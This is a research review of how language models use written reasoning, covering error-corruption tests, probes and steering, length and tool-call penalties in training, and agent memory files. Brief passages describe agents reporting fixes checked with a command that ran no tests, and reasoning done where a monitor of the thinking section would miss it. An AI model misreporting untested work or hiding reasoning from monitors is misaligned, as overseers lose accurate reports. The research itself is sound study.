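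A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in its thinking. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the thinking section. In one case, the model's thinking ended with an answer of $20, but its response gave the correct answer, $18. DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 8 to 32 billion parameters reached a wrong answer in their thinking but gave the correct one in their response on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, and openly corrected the error on under 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error on 43% of problems and recovered only in its response on 20%.

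Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. They found it on new problems that the models couldn't have memorized, and also when they hid the question so that the models had to work from the flawed thinking. But the response is also written text, so a model can redo a sum there. Yang and colleagues read 30 successful recoveries by the 70-billion-parameter model. In nine of them, the model returned to the original question only in its response, by reasoning step by step, so a monitor that reads only the thinking section would miss this.

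### Tests on larger models

Researchers have run corruption tests on much larger models, but mostly with easy problems. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to each of 100 GSM8K problems and had them finish it. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Correct answers after a sound beginning | Correct answers after an arithmetic error |
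|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and then gives away half. The altered solution gave his total as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another problem, the altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33, while Mistral Large used 33 without mentioning the error. These examples aren't a fair comparison of the models, because 89 is a much easier error to spot than 54.

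Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 percentage points here, although Jia and Mu found propagation in only 12% of its GSM8K continuations. A likely reason is that Jia and Mu excluded the nearly half of problems that Llama couldn't solve alone. Aravindan and Kejriwal also used solutions from the benchmark instead of the models' own chains. Their results for the large models agree with the difficulty gradient, since grade-school maths is easy for all of them, but don't show whether those models would follow errors on problems they find hard.

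*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) explains that the best proprietary models are difficult to test on their own thinking because their interfaces generally don't let an experimenter insert text there. The corrupted step has to go in the user's message instead, where a model may treat it as someone else's work. Among open models, starting the thinking with a wrong step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, but Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected.

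*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also finds that larger models depend less on their written reasoning. It suggests that they either can do more of the reasoning internally or have memorized the benchmark answers. A corruption test on a familiar benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Detecting and changing the outcome inside the model

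A model's activations might show whether it is about to follow an error. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple program that predicts a label from the activations. Jia and Mu's best probe on Gemma predicted whether an error would propagate with 86% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for distinguishing all three outcomes, at 75%, compared with 67% for always guessing the most common outcome.

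An earlier version of the probe scored 99.9% on the three outcomes, but that score depended on faulty labels. The labels were closely tied to the type of error inserted, so the probe could do well by recognizing the type. The corrected probes may still rely partly on recognizing the task, since errors propagate far more often on some tasks than on others.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that in five models a probe could detect almost perfectly whether the text contained an inserted error, but could not predict whether the error would affect the answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that probes detect reasoning errors better than asking a model how confident it is, and describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

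Researchers can test whether such a signal controls the outcome by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it writes. Jia and Mu steered Gemma along the direction their probe had used to recognize error propagation, but this had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases in which the model would otherwise have followed the error.

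Phan and colleagues had more success. They calculated the average difference between activations in responses that recovered from flawed thinking and activations in responses that followed correct thinking. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The words most closely associated with the difference included "wait", "actually" and "but", so adding it may make the model more doubtful in general. Phan and colleagues used reasoning models, while Jia and Mu steered only Gemma, which isn't a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether the different results come from the models or from how each team chose its directions.

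## Penalizing written tokens and tool calls in training

People who copy coloured blocks memorize more when each look at the original takes longer, because they have to wait through the delay themselves. With a language model, the person running it waits for the answer and pays for the computing power. If training rewards only right answers, a right answer gets the same reward after 5,000 tokens as after 50. Writing more tokens lowers the reward only if the developers include a penalty for them.

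### A price per token

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the number of tokens and λ the price of a token. The reward is then

R = c − λL.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two correct answers to a school maths problem in which two friends need $200 and have earned $83 and $91. The original model used 265 tokens, working out that they were $26 short in its thinking section and again in its response. After training with a length penalty, it did the calculation once, in 54 tokens. Without a length penalty, both answers would receive a reward of 1. If each token subtracted 0.001, a figure invented for illustration, the long answer would receive 0.735 and the short one 0.946.

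This kind of training compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so the penalty favours the short answer even though both are right. At 0.001 per token, the 211 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.211, so they increase the average reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 21 percentage points. A high penalty can also encourage guessing. A model that is always right after 700 tokens gets a reward of 0.3, while one that guesses within 5 tokens and is right 40% of the time gets 0.395 on average.

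Ling and colleagues used a different formula, the powered length penalty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns

R = 1 + α / L^γ.

With α at 4 and γ at 0.5, the two answers earn rewards of about 1.25 and 1.54. A right answer of any length earns more than a wrong one, but a large α can give quick guesses a higher average reward than long, reliable solutions.

### Lower prices for harder questions

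A fixed penalty per token may discourage the long reasoning that a hard question needs. The powered penalty treats length as a rough sign of difficulty and grows more slowly as answers get longer. Going from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 0.07, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01.

Other researchers judge a question's difficulty from several attempts at it. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) take the median length of the correct attempts as a target and penalize only the length beyond it. If no attempt is correct, they apply no length penalty.

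Even a simple length limit can be an effective penalty. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave no reward to any answer longer than a fixed limit. At the start of training, all 16 attempts earned nothing on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they were too long, so the model could learn little from those questions. After Liu and colleagues excluded questions on which every attempt earned the same reward and made two other changes to the learning algorithm, the model's answers became over 70% shorter and its accuracy recovered. Tightening the limit on questions that the model already answered reliably shortened the answers by another 11% to 15%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the accuracy losses in earlier work came more from the learning algorithm than from the design of the penalty.

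The penalty on written tokens can also depend on what a passage does. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) lowered the penalty by 10% for passages that set out reasoning or constraints and raised it by 10% for passages with repeated sentences. This shortened the average answer only to 6,963 tokens, from 7,188 with a penalty that ignored these differences, and accuracy stayed at about 62%.

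### Scoring each step by how much it helps

Li and colleagues decide which steps to charge for by measuring how much each one raises the probability of the right answer. They divide a chain of thought into steps of roughly equal length. After each step, they calculate how probable the model would find the right answer if it had to give it at that point. If x is the question, a is the right answer and |a| is its length in tokens, the value after step k is

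ℓ_k = log p(a | x, s₁, …, s_k) / |a|.

The score of step k is the amount by which ℓ_k exceeds the highest earlier value, or zero if it doesn't. Any penalty for excess length falls mainly on steps that helped little. Step k's share is proportional to e^(−g_k/τ), where g_k is the change in ℓ since the previous step and τ controls how unevenly the penalty is divided. The following invented example uses a one-token answer and sets τ to 1.

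| Step | Probability of the right answer afterwards | Score | Share of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 10% | | |
| 1. Restates the question | 10% | 0 | 31% |
| 2. Does the main calculation | 60% | 1.79 | 5% |
| 3. Considers a mistaken alternative | 50% | 0 | 38% |
| 4. Rejects the alternative | 60% | 0 | 26% |

Step 4 scores nothing because it only regains what step 3 lost. If such steps scored, a model could earn rewards by raising doubts and then settling them. A step that sets up an equation may also score nothing, although the next step depends on it. The training partly corrects for this by giving earlier tokens credit for later gains.

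Before this training, only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5, and such steps were rarer in longer chains. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training cut average length on six benchmarks from 9,988 tokens to 4,367, while accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, length fell by half and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%.

### Where the missing reasoning goes

If a model writes half as much and is just as accurate, it may be doing internally the reasoning it used to write down. Or the text it dropped may never have contributed to its answers, in which case the remaining steps should, on average, affect the answer more than the original steps did. Both explanations could be partly true, and unchanged accuracy is consistent with either.

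The removal and corruption tests could help distinguish these two explanations. If the computation has moved inside the model, the trained model should do better than the original when both must answer immediately. If training has only cut idle text, immediate answers should be no better than before, but altering one of the remaining written steps should change the final answer more often.

Ling and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on 3,200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then tested the models on GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

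| Model and questions | Tokens before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1,629 → 218 | 92.6% → 90.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH500 | 4,141 → 1,906 | 92.4% → 91.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 12,816 → 9,056 | 54.7% → 55.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 720 → 411 | 76.5% → 86.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH500 | 5,446 → 3,606 | 82.9% → 85.1% |
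| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 15,643 → 13,327 | 27.7% → 33.7% |

The larger model's answers became 87% shorter on the easiest set and 29% shorter on the hardest. The smaller model became more accurate, but extra practice on maths problems could have caused this even without a length penalty.

Before training, every answer had a thinking section. Afterwards, only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K answers and 162 of 500 MATH500 answers had one, but all 30 AIME answers still did. Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can distinguish questions simple enough to answer without thinking first.

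The shorter answers can still contain written reasoning. The 54-token answer to the question about the two friends has no thinking section, but it contains both calculations, 83 + 91 = 174 and 200 − 174 = 26. The original answer contained each of them twice, so at least in this example, training removed the duplicates. The larger model's average of 218 tokens on GSM8K also leaves plenty of room for written steps.

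A higher penalty removed text that the model needed. When Ling and colleagues raised α from 4 to 10, the larger model's answers on MATH500 shrank to 816 tokens and its accuracy fell to 78.9%. Its accuracy on AIME fell to 42.3%. If the model had done the lost computation internally, its accuracy should have held up. On GSM8K, the only set it had trained on, the model still got 87.6% right with 133 tokens. It seems to have learned to be brief on easy problems and carried this over to problems that needed more writing.

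### Deleting the steps during training

Researchers can move reasoning inside a model more directly by deleting the written steps during training than by penalizing them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write out the steps of a calculation. For 12 × 34, the model wrote the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. They then removed the first token of the steps and trained the model further, removed the next token, and so on until the model had to answer without any written steps. Removing tokens twice as fast gave worse results.

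With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same model trained to answer directly from the start got none of these problems right, and only 29% of four-digit multiplications. Results on GSM8K were more mixed.

| Correct answers on GSM8K | Trained to write steps, and writing them | Steps gradually deleted | Trained to answer directly |
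|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Mistral kept 13 of the 30 percentage points that written steps had added, and Phi-3 kept 3 of 46. So a model can learn to do internally some of the reasoning it used to write out, but how much depends on the task and the model.

These results don't show that a length penalty has the same effect. Deng and colleagues' models could only shorten their text by calculating internally, since the written steps for a GSM8K problem were already only about 20 tokens long. A model that writes 1,600 tokens for such a problem can cut most of them by dropping repetition, which is probably easier than learning to calculate internally.

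Later work has studied why gradual deletion succeeds and how to apply it to longer reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses parity, the task of finding whether an even or odd number of selected inputs equal −1. In the written steps, the model multiplies these inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. In the proof, the model learns to do these steps internally over log₂ k stages of training, where k is the number of selected inputs.

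*Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The copy is given the question and the first part of the reasoning, while the model in training is given only the question. To continue as the copy does, the model has to make up for the missing reasoning internally. The paper points out that earlier methods could usually match the original accuracy on the kind of task used in training, but that researchers hadn't investigated whether this carried over to other tasks.

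### Compressing GPT-OSS-120B

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how much the remaining text mattered after a length penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on difficult science questions. The penalty applied only when all the sampled answers to a question were right. The reward for each of those answers was

R = 1 − (L − L_med) / (L_max − L_med),

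where L_med and L_max are the median and greatest lengths in the group, and answers at or below the median earned the full 1. The longest answer therefore earned nothing, even though it was right.

Anwar and colleagues tested which passages mattered by having the model continue from progressively longer beginnings of each chain. They called a passage consequential if including it changed the probability of the chain's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

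| Chains of thought on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sentences | 70.8 | 24.1 |
| Chains with at least one consequential passage | 41.9% | 37.4% |
| Passages that were consequential | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The share of consequential passages fell slightly under the penalty, by an amount that could easily be chance. It should have risen sharply if the penalty had removed only idle text. This counts against the idea that penalizing tokens leaves mainly consequential steps, at least for this model and penalty. The measure could miss passages that can each compensate for the other's removal, but the same problem affected the longer chains.

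The text also became a less complete account of the reasoning. Another language model gave each chain a single score from 0 to 4 for how easy it was to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The model may have done some of the missing reasoning internally, or it may have skipped it. Testing the model's immediate answers before and after compression would help distinguish these explanations.

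Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model again, rewarding a chain if it made the model's answer more probable than the other chains sampled for the same question did. In one setting, this recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the token savings. The share of consequential passages rose to between 31% and 33%, depending on the setting, with chains of 32 to 35 sentences. The uncertainty ranges still overlap with those for the compressed model, and simply rewarding longer chains also restored the rating fairly well. But the results suggest that answers can depend more on short chains if training rewards this directly.

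### Taking written reasoning away from a trained model

People who expect to have a list rehearse less, and they remember less if someone takes the list away. Similarly, a model trained to reason in writing might not learn to do the same reasoning internally. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a base model to reason in writing and another to answer the same questions directly, then make both answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the first copy did worse, the difference would show how much learning to rely on writing had hurt its ability to reason internally.

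Both copies must start from the same base model. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some changes in architecture also help. Comparing a new reasoning model with an older ordinary one would mix these effects with the effect of learning to write.

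Deng and colleagues' experiment comes close to a withdrawal test. Mistral solved 68% of the GSM8K problems when it was trained to write out steps and could write them, and 38% when it was trained to answer directly. The missing figure is the accuracy of the model trained to write steps when it can no longer write them. A score of 25%, for instance, would mean that relying on writing had left it 13 points below the model trained to answer directly, while 45% would mean that practice in writing had taught it something it could use without writing.

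Both outcomes are plausible. Deng and colleagues found that removing even one more token from the steps made the model's errors jump until it had trained on the shorter version. But they point out that written steps both teach the model how to solve the problem and give it something to read as it works. After gradual deletion, Mistral wrote no steps and still scored 13 points higher than the model that had never trained on them.

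A model that has always written before answering may also do badly on the test at first because the short format is unfamiliar, as Ward and colleagues noted about their own tests of immediate answers. Researchers could let it practice answering directly, but too much practice would teach it the skill they wanted to measure.

### Free tool calls

Many models can also search the web or run a program while they answer. These tool calls draw on something outside the model, and developers can penalize them in training too. *SMART* (2025) calls it tool overuse when a model relies on tools for questions it could have answered alone. The researchers first find the questions that a model answers correctly without tools. The overuse rate is the share of those questions on which the model still calls at least one tool when tools are available.

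*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) follows earlier work in using "cognitive offloading" to mean unnecessary tool calls. This is narrower than Risko and Gilbert's definition, which also covers offloading that helps. The paper reports that models make more redundant calls as reinforcement learning improves their reasoning with tools.

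Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each tool call subtracts κ. A call is then worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than κ. People in Hu and colleagues' experiment faced the same kind of choice when they could give up points for a hint. If κ is zero, even a tiny improvement justifies a call, so a model rewarded only for right answers has a reason to use a calculator even for sums it almost always gets right.

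In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the reward would reduce tool calls. When they rewarded only right answers, tool use rose during training. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, calls on maths benchmarks fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. The models may have done the same calculations in writing instead, so the drop doesn't show that the work moved inside the model. Counting written tokens before and after would help show which happened.

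Penalizing tool calls can go wrong in the same way as penalizing tokens. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* warns that a general penalty encourages a model to cut calls whether or not it needs them, which lowers accuracy. The penalty also doesn't distinguish between questions or adjust as the model learns during training. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar problem with instructions. Prompts discouraging unnecessary calls gave only limited control, and each call saved on hard tasks lowered accuracy substantially.

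### Whether models look up what they don't know

An efficient model would use tools mainly on questions it couldn't answer alone. Zeng and colleagues tested whether 16 models do this on GSM8K. They had each model try every problem eight times without tools, and counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it at least four times. They then let each model decide whether to use tools.

| Average for each group of models | Tool calls per easy problem | Tool calls per hard problem | Change in accuracy with tools, easy problems | Change in accuracy with tools, hard problems |
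|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −6.8 points | +29.6 points |
| Four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | −3.3 points | +10.8 points |
| Six general models with public weights | 0.86 | 0.93 | −14.5 points | +1.5 points |

The models used tools almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, although tools helped the leading models far more on hard problems. Exceptions included Qwen3-8B, which made 0.56 calls per easy problem and 0.92 per hard one, and ReTool-32B, which made slightly more calls on easy problems.

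The changes in accuracy are probably exaggerated. Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty using the model's attempts without tools, then compared those same attempts with its attempts using tools. Some problems will have counted as easy because the model was lucky, and its accuracy on those would tend to fall on further attempts even without tools. For the same reason, accuracy on the hard problems would tend to rise.

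A second test included competition problems and used 1,024 unaided attempts per problem, which gives a much better estimate of what a model can do alone. Tool use again showed no consistent relation to the model's success rate without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it nearly always solved alone, while both it and Gemini 3 often made none on problems they solved less than 20% of the time. That average is much higher than Qwen3-8B's in the first test, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

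Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know. The extra calls on easy problems don't establish this, because a model may call a tool it doesn't need when calls aren't penalized. The missing calls on hard problems are better evidence, since a model should have the most reason to make an unpenalized call when it is likely to fail without one. But models may skip these calls because a calculation tool is little help to a model that can't work out what to calculate. The test also used only maths problems. A model's decisions about when to search for a fact might match its knowledge more closely, since it either remembers the fact or doesn't.

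There is also evidence that models hold information about whether they need a tool but don't act on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a simple classifier to predict whether a model needs a tool, based on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Using these predictions to decide when to call tools reduced unnecessary calls and preserved accuracy on hard tasks. Similarly, the younger children in Redshaw and colleagues' experiment expected to forget more but didn't set more reminders. The comparison has limits, because a classifier can succeed by recognizing types of question that usually need a tool, without detecting anything about what the model knows.

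## Memory files kept by long-running agents

An agent that works on a task for hours or days often needs written notes. Its context window gradually fills with code, test results and web pages, and the software that runs it eventually deletes or shortens the older text. The agent's weights don't change as it works, so they can't hold what it has found out. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

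Developers also have a reason to clear text before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that models recall information less accurately as their context gets longer.

A note in a file is a second copy while the original text is still in the context, as in duplicative offloading. Clearing the text makes the file the only copy. A person who loses her shopping list usually remembers some of it, but after a full reset an agent without notes has nothing left from the session. Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool* quotes a warning that Claude automatically receives with the tool: "Your context window might be reset at any moment". In the experiments on people's trust in lists, participants risked losing the list, whereas Claude risks losing the context.

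### A test command that stops working

Suppose Claude is fixing bugs in pyflow, a program that analyses Python code. With the memory tool, it can create, read, edit and delete files in a folder that persists between sessions. In the first session, the user asks Claude never to edit a certain file, and Claude works out how to run one group of tests. It saves the user's request and the test command, `pytest tests/ifds`. The software then clears the context. At the start of the next session, Claude reads its notes, as its instructions require, and finds the request and the command there.

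Meanwhile, the developers have moved the tests to another folder. Claude fixes a bug and runs the test command from its notes, passing the output through `tail`, a second command that shows only the last few lines. No tests run, but `tail` finishes successfully, so the computer reports success. Unless Claude reads the output carefully, it will report a fix that it never tested.

The session is invented, but the outdated command comes from a real project, pyflow. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes how pyflow's developers moved these tests in July 2026 but left the old command in AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for instructions in every session. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed a bug, ran the old command and needed two more attempts to test its fix. With the right command in the file, it needed only one.

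In the invented session, nothing in the code records the user's request, so after the reset Claude can learn of it only from the note. Claude could have done without the saved command, because a quick search of the repository would find the tests.

### Summaries, files and searchable stores

The simplest design is a running summary, which developers call compaction. When the context is nearly full, a model summarizes the conversation and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs in its summary and adds the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can omit a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. A milder method, which Anthropic recommends for results the agent can fetch again, deletes old tool results but keeps a record of each call.

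An agent can also edit its own files. When Claude plays Pokémon, it keeps maps, tallies and notes on which attacks work, and reads them after each context reset. For long software projects, Anthropic advises developers to have the agent create a progress log and a list of features in its first session. In each later session, the agent reads these files first, updates them before finishing, and marks a feature as complete only after testing it.

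A searchable store can hold far more than an agent can read at once. The software searches for entries related to the current task and adds them to the agent's context. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes several such systems, including Mem0, which extracts important facts from conversations, and A-MEM, which links notes into a network. The agent can miss a fact it saved if the search doesn't return it.

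These designs also differ in how they select what to write. A developer can set a fixed rule, such as saving every attempt at a task. With the memory tool, the model selects what to write, guided by its instructions. Reinforcement learning can also train a policy for making this selection, as in Memory-R1.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) argues that the surrounding software, rather than the model, should decide when a note enters the context. It cites a benchmark, MEM-TRACK, on which agents with memory tools systematically failed to use them over long tasks. It also cites evidence that models are much worse at acting on a standing instruction at the right moment than at retrieving a fact when asked. People have a similar problem when they must remember to press a key whenever a certain word appears.

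### Scores with and without memory

AI labs have published little detail about how much memory files help. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, on the company's own set of search tasks, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and clearing them and adding the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both figures are relative to the same starting score, the score with the memory tool was about 8% higher than with clearing alone (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). The post announced the tool alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't include the scores or the name of the model tested.

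Stronger models may make better use of their notes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that memory files improved the model's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. But a memory system uses tokens that the agent could have used for the task. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, in which a plain agent matched or outperformed agents with added memory systems when all used the same number of tokens.

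*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives much fuller results. Wang and colleagues let agents practise for ten rounds, then tested them on new tasks with their memory frozen. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) and science tasks (ScienceWorld). Some agents stored records of their past attempts, some stored rules that a model had inferred from those records, and some stored both. Wang and colleagues' own design stores only the records. For each new task, the agent either uses the records directly or first writes itself some guidance, which it discards afterwards.

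| Success on new tasks | No stored memory | Past attempts | Inferred rules | Both | Past attempts and temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
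| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Memory nearly always helped, but storing more was not always better. Adding rules to the stored past attempts lowered success in seven of the nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues also compared agents that discarded guidance after each task with agents that saved the same kind of guidance for later tasks. Saving it lowered Llama's success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% and Qwen's from 96.0% to 92.7%.

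Mistakes stored in memory files may perpetuate themselves. A bad rule leads to a bad attempt, the agent stores a record of the attempt, and a model later infers the same bad rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't correct that record. So far, the only evidence for this cycle is an association between earlier and later rules. Saved guidance might also do worse simply because the agent wrote it for a different task.

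This design penalizes writing guidance. The program that decides whether to write any learns from earlier results and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each extra call to the model. When Wang and colleagues removed this penalty for Qwen, the agent wrote guidance more often but succeeded less. Much larger penalties reduced both its use of guidance and its success.

### Imitating stored attempts

An agent that stores its own attempts also stores its mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and followed one of four rules for adding more.

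| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that the known right answer confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was clearly worse than storing nothing new on two of the three tasks. Storing only correct attempts was best on all three, but that required the right answers, which an agent working on a new problem doesn't have. When a language model judged the attempts instead, the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples.

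Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a stored task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This correlation alone is weak evidence of imitation, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. The harm from storing every attempt is better evidence that agents repeat what they find in memory, including errors.

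### Examples that matter and advice that doesn't

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested stored memory by corrupting either records of past attempts or short pieces of advice drawn from them.

Altering the records of past attempts lowered success much more than altering the advice. In one system, several agents using Qwen3-235B shared a memory and succeeded on 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Replacing one set of human-selected attempts with attempts at unrelated tasks lowered success to 47.8%, while replacing the advice with meaningless symbols left it at 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own past attempts lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while altering the advice had little consistent effect.

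Another system gave agents only advice. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the advice lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but garbling it or replacing it with symbols made little difference. The agents seem to have benefited from having some text there without relying on what it meant, much like the models that did better with dots before their answers.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents often disregard condensed advice. Their tests support this for the advice they used, but don't show whether agents would ignore a plausible falsehood. In the paper's example of garbled advice, markers such as "[CORRUPTED_561]" replace a few words and leave most of the meaning clear. Replacing the advice with unrelated advice or symbols removes useful information without giving the agent anything wrong to follow.

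Average success can also hide the effects of advice that helps with some tasks and harms others. In one case, a user asked how much money to expect back from an order cancelled in 2022. The agent had a stored note with advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It followed this advice and answered $2,126.32, the total of a different order. Without the advice, it opened the details and correctly answered $365.42.

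Some tasks hardly require memory files. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on a set of factual questions with its stored records and advice intact, and 63% to 65% when Zhao and colleagues altered either one. The model could probably answer many of the questions without its notes, so altering the notes had little effect.

### Checking notes against the current state

Mehtiyev and colleagues tested whether agents check an instruction that is easy to verify. They took three outdated lines from real projects: pyflow's test command, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs with each line left as it was, corrected, or removed.

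With the outdated line in place, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs for the test command, 55 of 80 for the procedure and none of 84 for the code location. The difference came mainly from what the tasks required. Every bug fix in pyflow needed a test, but no task needed the file whose location was wrong. Agents sometimes followed an outdated line even when they had better information. In 12 of 20 runs, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the bug report named the right place.

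In 130 of the 133 runs where the agent used an old path, it went on to find the right one, typically within two tool calls, and agents fixed the bug in nearly all the runs in the experiment. But in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated test command, Sonnet first checked its fix with a command that ran no tests. Agents mentioned the outdated path in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs, and none corrected the file, so the error would still be there for the next session. The developers had written these files, and nobody had asked the agents to maintain them. An agent might take more care of its own notes, especially if it was instructed to keep them up to date.

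Trusting an unchecked note can still be reasonable. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) treats the decision as a choice between trusting a stored fact, verifying it and solving the problem again. A simple version of the first two options makes the trade-off clear. If q is the chance that a note is out of date, L is the loss from acting on it when it is, and c is the cost of checking, then checking first is worthwhile when

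qL > c.

Sonnet averaged 5.8 tool calls with the correct test command and 7.8 with either an outdated command or none, so the loss L from an outdated command was about two calls. If checking the folder takes one call, it saves calls on average only when the command is more likely than not to be wrong. This calculation leaves out the risk of submitting an untested fix. The loss is also much larger when an agent sends a payment to a phone number that now belongs to someone else.

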